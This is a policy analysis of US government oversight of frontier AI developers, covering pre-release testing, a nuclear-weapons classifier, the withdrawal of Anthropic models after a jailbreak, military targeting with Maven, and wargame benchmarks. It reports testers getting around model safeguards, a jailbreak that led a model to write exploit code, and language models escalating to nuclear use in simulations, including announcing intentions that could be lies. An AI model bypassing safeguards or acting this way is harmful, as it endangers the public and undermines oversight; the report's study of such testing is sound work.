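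Government staff carry out CAISI's evaluations, and specialists from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where experts can ask the model questions that the developer's employees may not be cleared to see.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers still hadn't released. It can't easily publish results about a product that is still a trade secret, and a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers. But it has published some results, including a November 2024 report with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier, so the results weren't available to anyone deciding whether to use it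 at launch.

Until June 2026, the developer decided whether to release the model. NIST describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to block a launch. CAISI could tell a company that its safeguards were weak, and the company could fix them, disagree or launch anyway.

CAISI also evaluates companies' models while serving as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and developing best practices, and these two roles may conflict. The agreements are voluntary and a company could stop cooperating, so an evaluator that depends on companies for early access may hesitate to embarrass them.

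### The classifier for nuclear-weapons questions

Anthropic can't easily test whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment.

The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Neither side could share its best test material, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy. So Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results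 to the NNSA to check. They repeated this several times to make the classifier more precise.

In the preliminary test that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missing about one in 19, and didn't flag any harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also highlighted the miss rate.

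About 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful, because all the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts produced errors on 3.8% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Harmful prompts make up a far smaller share of real conversations, and the test had relatively few harmless prompts with which to measure false alarms. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 80 right.

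The classifier did produce false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic, flagging some conversations that discussed nuclear weapons only in connection with events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, though the testers presumably weren't trying to evade a nuclear filter in particular.

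Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It isn't clear whether any of them has adopted it. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months later, is about a related problem, the theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian facilities. The Forum still described uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build and deploy. A rival may also need its own arrangement with the NNSA to adapt the classifier to its users and check that it works.

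The classifier therefore shows that a partnership can improve one company's safeguards, but not yet that it can set a standard. Anthropic built the filter using the NNSA's knowledge of which questions were dangerous, so the partnership doesn't fit the usual picture of companies teaching officials. It was also vulnerable to politics, as became clear when the NNSA paused its use of Anthropic's models during the Pentagon dispute.

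### The June order on early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in response to models like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release in April. The order gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait longer for access.

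Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analysis, reported that officials had considered 90 days. It also predicted that developers might find the framework close to mandatory, because staying out could damage their reputations and attract scrutiny.

In the order, Trump ruled out using these provisions to require a licence or any other approval before release. Legal analysts at Just Security thought he had little choice, because he hadn't invoked any statute that would support such a requirement. They expected courts to stop officials who tried to impose one without a plausible legal basis.

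Anthropic had some part in this policy. The company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. Counting back from 30 June, the work began around 21 April, a few days after Amodei met senior White House officials about Mythos. The company dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national cyber director's office, among others. It didn't say which parts of the order it had suggested.

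### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and they can also cover foreigners inside the United States. The department applied them to two models that Anthropic had released that week:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber defenders |
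| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to customers worldwide |

Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it had to shut the models down for everyone.

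The two models are the same underneath, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, might have given the public the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for defenders. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its staff found that much weaker models, including some from its competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. It also pointed out that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before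 launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If the administration did seek a pause, Anthropic used its right under the voluntary system to go ahead anyway, a right the Commerce Department took away three days later.

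To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Because that assessment included the old safeguards, it is harder to see the withdrawal as CAISI's technical judgement. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The June order had said it wouldn't require approval before release.

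### OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided a forced withdrawal by agreeing to a restriction in advance. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, after showing the model to officials for a month. Altman had met White House officials in early June. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that he also discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch.

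OpenAI described this as a voluntary response to a government request, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's case. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants and that OpenAI hadn't expected such severe limits. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept useful tools from customers and cyber defenders.

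On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The delay was short, but OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on the first day. It changed that plan two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so the administration's request clearly implied a threat, even if no official stated one.

Commentators with very different politics concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepted that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. It mainly objected to secret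 rules with no limits set by Congress. For example, officials who help choose who gets a model early could give it to one political party before an election but not the other.

### Did developers' own warnings lead to these powers?

The Center for American Progress traces the June order to Anthropic's public statement that Mythos was dangerous. But the company was describing a real ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one test, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Officials might have learned about the model anyway, from CAISI's evaluators or the companies in Project Glasswing.

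The tests for "covered" models in Trump's order concern only cyber capabilities. Developers had warned for years about biological weapons and losing control of AI, and had written both into their safety frameworks, yet the order set no threshold for either. This suggests that a demonstration of what a model could do persuaded officials more than general warnings did. Anthropic's announcement probably hastened the order, and the company's decision to hold Mythos back gave officials a precedent for releasing a model to selected partners first.

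The warnings are a weaker explanation for the export controls. Anthropic's description of Mythos would have made any jailbreak of Fable 5 seem more alarming, but the company also said publicly that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. An official who took both statements seriously wouldn't have treated one narrow jailbreak as a reason to withdraw the model.

In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian think tank, thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The Pentagon dispute makes this political motive plausible, and it could help explain why officials acted so abruptly. It doesn't explain why they also restricted GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had been cooperating with them for weeks. Concern about cyberattacks explains both cases, though hostility may have determined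 how harshly the government treated Anthropic.

Anthropic had asked for something similar in principle. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it amusing that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted this kind of oversight, but describes the result as "the worst version" of a licensing system. Anthropic had helped persuade the government that the problem was urgent, but it had much less say over the solution.

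After the government used force, Anthropic offered it even more help. The company promised earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, computing power for their research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also promised to help write a voluntary industry-wide standard. The use of force therefore gave Anthropic a reason to become more involved in official testing, and may increase the company's influence over the tests.

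### The Pentagon's working group

The Pentagon planned a more direct way for companies to advise officials. When OpenAI announced changes to its Pentagon contract on 2 March 2026, it said the department would convene a working group of leaders from frontier developers, cloud companies, and the department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

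It is unclear whether the group has met. OpenAI gave no date for a first meeting and didn't say whether the group would make recommendations or publish anything. The announcement shows that the Pentagon was willing to listen to suppliers, but it isn't evidence that suppliers changed a rule.

If the Pentagon invited only companies that had accepted its contract terms to join the group, it would hear from the suppliers least likely to object to those terms. The group, as OpenAI describes it, includes nobody who represents the people whom military AI might harm or put under surveillance.

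### The worry about regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends public rules to serve its private interests. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how this might happen. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

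Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named ordinary advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named management of the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned the deference that officials may give to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

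These numbers reflect which channels the experts considered important, not how well each one works. The interviewer also showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. The interviews took place before the testing agreements, so they aren't evidence of whether the agreements made matters better or worse.

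Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and rules that burden the businesses using a model but not its developer. Economists have traditionally worried more that established companies would support strict rules to keep out competitors. Early government testing could have that effect because Anthropic can assign a team to work with evaluators and give them computing power, while a start-up with 30 employees might struggle to do either.

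Yew and Judge argue that safety testing can displace regulation. When a company develops the tests, they say, officials come to treat it as the technical authority, and its promises to act on the results make self-regulation look respectable. They cite OpenAI's 2023 advice that the government put effort into improving the "nascent" methods for measuring risk. A government could follow that advice for years without requiring anything of developers.

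In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market, even though the company had cooperated with government testing for nearly two years. This counts against a simple version of this argument. But the episode led to more voluntary promises and no new law. Officials had shown that they could act harshly, but they had not decided what developers must do.

### Why officials need the companies' help

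The usual defense of developer involvement is that officials don't know enough to write good tests by themselves. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model without its safeguards, and its staff know where earlier versions failed. If officials wrote a cyber test alone, they might choose tasks that every current model can do, or measure an ability that real attackers don't need. Wei and colleagues accept much of this and say that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge.

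That justifies asking companies for information, but it is a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's engineers may know better than anyone how often a filter fails, but they have no special knowledge of how many failures the public should tolerate. The work on the nuclear classifier kept these questions fairly separate, because the NNSA decided what counted as dangerous and checked the results.

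### How to tell expert help from capture

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to policy harmful to the public interest. This excludes harmful policies that companies had no part in and company suggestions that improve a policy. Harm to the public interest is especially hard to establish, since the 17 experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Records of how a rule changed would help distinguish good advice from capture. Officials reportedly considered a 90-day review and settled on 30 days. If CAISI's evaluators had said they could finish their tests in 30 days, the change would look like a response to good advice. If developers had asked for it because delays cost them sales, and evaluators had objected that they needed longer, it would look much more like capture.

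A proposed standard for jailbreaks offers another test. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much more can the user do than with tools that are already widely available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
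- How easily can someone find out about it?

These are sensible questions, and a shared scale could prevent another panic over a minor flaw. But by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question, so Anthropic is helping to write a standard that would have supported its side of the dispute. The first question also makes the scale more lenient over time. As freely available models improve, a jailbreak adds less to what an attacker could already do, so its score falls even if it could still do as much damage.

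Independent experts could check the scale by scoring old jailbreaks from several companies without knowing whose models they came from. If the scores matched the harm that followed, the scale would be useful no matter who wrote it. Officials should reject the scale if dangerous jailbreaks scored low whenever a high score would have forced a drafting company to withdraw a product.

It would also help to know whether evaluators publish results that embarrass the companies they depend on. The 2024 report on Claude's safeguards is a good sign, but it is a single report from an earlier administration. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and finding independent funding, so that evaluators rely less on the industry. An evaluator who uses Anthropic's computers and works beside its staff can still be honest, but would find it harder to continue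 testing after a dispute with the company.

Outsiders can't yet apply most of these tests to the most important standard. The administration reportedly finished its framework for covered models in early August 2026 but didn't publish it. In mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). If the nonprofit obtains the text and the companies' submissions, researchers could compare what developers asked for with what they got.

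## Whether high-stakes use makes developers more or less careful

High-stakes use can make a developer more careful in some ways and less careful in others. A government evaluator may test a model for a few weeks, but a military customer uses it for months on work that no test fully reproduced. The failures the customer finds could help the developer improve later models, and the customer may demand better security and reliability than an ordinary business would. But it may also want a model that refuses less, keep failures secret, and press for quick releases of new versions.

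### Testing before release

In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national-security agencies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models were better with intelligence documents and foreign languages, and would "refuse less" when working with classified information. The company said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models but gave no results. The same tests may not be enough, since a model that works well in an office could still give bad advice in a war.

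Researchers outside the companies have built tests closer to military use. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this experiment to argue that nobody can yet verify that a model won't make a catastrophic military decision.

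In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a lie, and secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

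Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table gives the share of those appearances in which it went at least this far:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini's 7% comes from a single game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

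The effect of deadlines matters more for testing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was cautious. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

In Payne's game, no model ever chose one of the eight available concessions, even when losing. But the game had a winner and a loser, and Payne didn't have people play it for comparison, so it can't show that the models are more aggressive than real leaders.

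Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used simpler questions and many more of them. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of which concerned a crisis that could escalate. In those, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

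In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The answers were unstable, though. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once wouldn't know that the next answer might be very different. The researchers used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. A customer could lower it to make the answers more consistent, but that wouldn't necessarily make them more cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

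The models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. They also had no correct answers or human responses to compare the models' choices with, and the multiple-choice questions left out some diplomatic options that a model might have suggested.

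Both experiments used commercial models that developers have since improved on, and neither tested the versions on classified networks. They are more useful as examples of what a careful developer could test before selling to a military. Because outsiders have done much of this testing so far, it is weak evidence that military sales have made developers more careful.

### Standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors

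Airliner engineers must meet much stricter requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a failure that would kill several people to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on aircraft systems, adds that no single failure should cause such a catastrophe.

No manufacturer could prove by test flights alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident, it would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years with one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore use backup systems and analyse how systems could fail together. If two instruments fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

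The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. A manufacturer would have trouble showing this for two copies of the same language model, because they often make the same mistakes. When aircraft software is too complex to test in every possible state, the manufacturer has to check the requirements and the design at each stage of development, more rigorously if a failure would do more harm.

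Nuclear regulators use numbers too, but less strictly. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2000), who managed the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommended keeping an objective of no more than one severe core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For 100 reactors, that would average one accident a century. He described such figures as targets. They weren't legal limits, but regulators could use them to define "how safe is safe enough".

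Frontier developers publish many test scores, but no comparable limit on how often a model may make a deadly mistake in military planning. Their published figures for filters allow a rough comparison with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment:

| Safety integrity level | How often the equipment may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
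| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 1 | 1% to 10% |

Anthropic's nuclear-weapons classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts in its preliminary test, which would put it at level 1. The filter that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on the market blocked more than 99% of attempts using one jailbreak, which would reach level 2 for that technique. These comparisons are generous because the engineers' levels apply to equipment in its real setting, whereas Anthropic ran prepared tests. They are also harsh, because most missed prompts wouldn't lead to a disaster.

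Language models are at least cheap to test. A tester needs about 30,000 realistic requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one request in 10,000. Jensen and colleagues collected more than ten times as many responses. It is harder to decide which answers count as failures and to make the requests resemble those a model would receive in a real war.

### Are armed forces lowering the standard?

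*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the rush to adopt military AI is replacing established safety standards with weaker ones. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought engineers should estimate the likelihood and consequences of an accident, and a democratic society should decide how much of that risk to accept. No legislature has made this decision for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say developers have therefore made it themselves, and have used competition with China and speculative future catastrophes to justify moving fast.

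Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse developers of using the terms of safety engineering without its substance. In other industries, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets a limit set in advance for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to help set the limit. AI companies also rely on "red-teaming", in which testers look for harmful outputs from a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design for specific conditions and would never approve "vehicles" in general.

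Testing a whole system matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a targeting system transcribes a phone call, translates it, identifies the speaker and estimates how many civilians are nearby. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only about 81% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli system that used phone signals to estimate the number of civilians in an area. The system did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

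They expect lower military standards to spread, because armed forces and civilian industries borrow standards from each other. Police, border agencies and energy companies could then accept less reliable systems too.

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI developers' tests fall well short of safety engineering, but they offer less evidence that military sales are the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks with few numerical limits in 2023, before their large military sales. Civilian customers also buy models without the guarantees that safety engineering would provide.

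The Pentagon's later behaviour supports their argument better. In the January 2026 memo that required "any lawful use" clauses, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. He also wanted the military to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A developer that needed three months to test a military version would be at a disadvantage.

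They go too far in rejecting average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. If tired analysts mistranslate 3% of messages and a model mistranslates 1%, refusing to use the model could also lead to deaths. To compare them fairly, the military would have to measure both error rates and check that its staff can catch the model's mistakes as well as they catch each other's.

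### Safeguards after release

Developers do learn from misuse when they can see it. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In response, the company banned the accounts, built a classifier to recognise this kind of activity, added another detection method, and sent technical details to the authorities. Anthropic didn't say how many later attacks the classifier caught.

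Misuse can also lead developers to change their usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited a March 2025 threat report to explain a new section, effective that September, on attacks against computers and networks. The section clarified what Anthropic could ban a customer for, but a written rule doesn't by itself stop a model from helping with an attack.

This kind of learning depends on seeing what users do. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it learned of problems on classified networks only if the customer reported them. A customer is more likely to report a refusal that blocks its work than its own misuse, and Anthropic built Claude Gov around government customers' feedback.

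Claude Gov lacked the commercial version's filters, which is the clearest evidence that a military customer can weaken a safeguard. The same company made both versions and faced the same competitors, so competition alone can't explain the difference. The difference had legitimate reasons, since intelligence analysts have to read about attacks and weapons, and the government vets them first. But vetted staff can still make mistakes or receive improper orders.

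OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work at first because it didn't think its safeguards were ready, and that it refuses to remove important safeguards to improve performance on national-security tasks. If that is accurate, the prospect of classified work led OpenAI to build safeguards for that setting before selling there.

### Security against theft and intrusion

A developer that learns to protect a model to military standards could use the same methods for its other products. But public examples of a developer applying a security requirement from classified work to its commercial models are hard to find. The closest is Anthropic's nuclear-weapons classifier, which the company built with help from government weapons experts and then used on ordinary conversations, although it protects against misuse rather than theft of the model.

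Anthropic's best-documented security improvement was prompted by its own safety framework rather than by customer demand. In May 2025, the company applied its Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, including limits on how quickly data can leave the systems where it keeps the model. The framework required this because Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

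Military use also gives attackers more reason to target a model. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that armed forces use models closely related to the ones the public can buy. An attacker could practise on the public version, or plant misleading material on websites the developer uses for training. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

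Protecting the customer's copy of a model doesn't secure the developer's own research systems. OpenAI already had military contracts when hundreds of its agents hacked Hugging Face.

### The Iran war and the disclosure of failures

After an airliner crashes in the United States, investigators publish what they find, and other manufacturers can look for the same fault. When a military system fails, secrecy usually prevents this. Khlaaf and Myers West add that AI companies keep trade secrets, so outsiders may know little about either the model or how the military used it.

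The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The US military was still using Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to newspaper reports summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, Maven combined satellite images and other intelligence, suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. It also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

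The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this was ten times what had been possible before Maven. The total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Speed makes small error rates matter more. If 99.9% of 13,000 targets were correct, 13 would be wrong. The pace doesn't show how long anybody spent on each target, because many people can review targets at the same time and the military may have chosen some long before the war. But experts told Tech Brew that human oversight was becoming a rubber stamp. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly worked as programmed, and that people may have been unable to keep up.

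On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, but nobody had properly updated the military's record of it.

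Pentagon reviewers blamed a strike on an Iranian school on old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to details of their unpublished review obtained by Bloomberg. Erfan (2026) relayed these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, thought a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon hasn't settled the question publicly.

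It isn't publicly known whether Claude contributed to the recommendation. Maven has many parts, and another one could have supplied the old record. A better language model wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the information it had might not have shown that the record was wrong. Someone might have noticed the error by checking a recent photograph.

Anthropic's two prohibitions probably didn't cover this use either. Maven recommended targets and people were supposed to approve them, so it wasn't a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's terms also didn't guarantee people enough time to check the targets.

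After the strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The added AI checks could catch outdated records, but they could also increase the dependence on AI that the reviewers had criticised. There is no public sign that Anthropic received the review or changed a model because of it. If the Pentagon doesn't share what went wrong, even a developer that wants to be careful can't learn from the failure.

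### Whether developers kept their commitments

Anthropic's first exceptions to its usage policy for government customers were narrow. Under the exceptions described in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding human traffickers or warning of possible military action.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page still online in late 2025, set conditions for these exceptions. The company would consider whether the model suited the task, what the law allowed the agency to do, what safeguards were in place, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency had, and whether the agency was willing to keep talking to Anthropic. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, so they didn't cover the more dangerous ones. The bans on designing or using weapons, domestic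 surveillance and "malicious cyber operations" remained.

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could argue that a lawful military operation isn't malicious, and the help page may not have described every government contract. Still, a reader of that page wouldn't have expected Anthropic to allow such operations. The exceptions had grown as the military used Claude more, although Anthropic kept its two main prohibitions even though doing so seriously hurt the company.

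OpenAI's claim that it waited until its safeguards were ready is also hard to assess. Altman admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement of its classified agreement, and it had to add language about surveillance within days. The contract language was evidently not ready when OpenAI announced the agreement, although the safeguards may have been.

The Pentagon contract was such a small share of Anthropic's sales that dependence on the money explains little of the company's behaviour. Anthropic may have cared more about influence, prestige and a mission it believed in. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

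Military pressure and competition are much harder to separate. Anthropic weakened its promise to delay dangerous models in the same week that Hegseth threatened the company, but Kaplan blamed rival developers, and competition from them is enough to explain the change. Growing commercial sales could also have made Anthropic less willing to delay a release. California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January, gave the company a legal reason to be more careful, so if Anthropic disclosed more in 2026 than in 2024, that may have had nothing to do with its government customers.

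A comparison with similar companies that don't sell to armed forces would help show whether military sales affect how careful developers are, but all the leading American developers make such sales. Chinese developers without Pentagon contracts also received poor grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a company can be careless without selling to the US military. But Chinese developers operate under different laws, so they are a poor comparison for Anthropic or OpenAI.

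### "Better us than others"

Developers that sell to armed forces often argue that the military will use AI anyway, so it is better for a careful company to supply it. OpenAI says the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because its adversaries are adopting the technology. Anthropic supported the military for similar reasons.

This argument depends on how much the military would use AI without the careful supplier. Suppose a careful company's model leads to 2 wrongful strikes per 1,000 and a careless company's model leads to 3. If the military will carry out 1,000 strikes either way, the careful supplier prevents one wrongful strike. But if the military carries out 2,000 strikes because the careful company's model is better, there will be 4 wrongful strikes instead of 3.

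The tenfold increase that CSIS described suggests that technology can change the number of strikes, although Palantir's software may have contributed more than Claude did. More strikes could in theory shorten a war and save lives. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first attack, the war with Iran still had no clear winner.

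Anthropic's removal also makes it possible to ask whether the replacements were in fact less careful:

- **OpenAI** had the same C+ as Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index. Its contract is weaker on autonomous weapons, but by its own account it runs filters on classified work, which Anthropic didn't.
- **Google** had a slightly lower grade and reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request.
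- **xAI** had a much lower grade. In July 2025, its Grok chatbot praised Hitler on the social network X, less than a week before the Pentagon announced the company's award. xAI also released Grok 4 that month without publishing a safety report, and added one in August.

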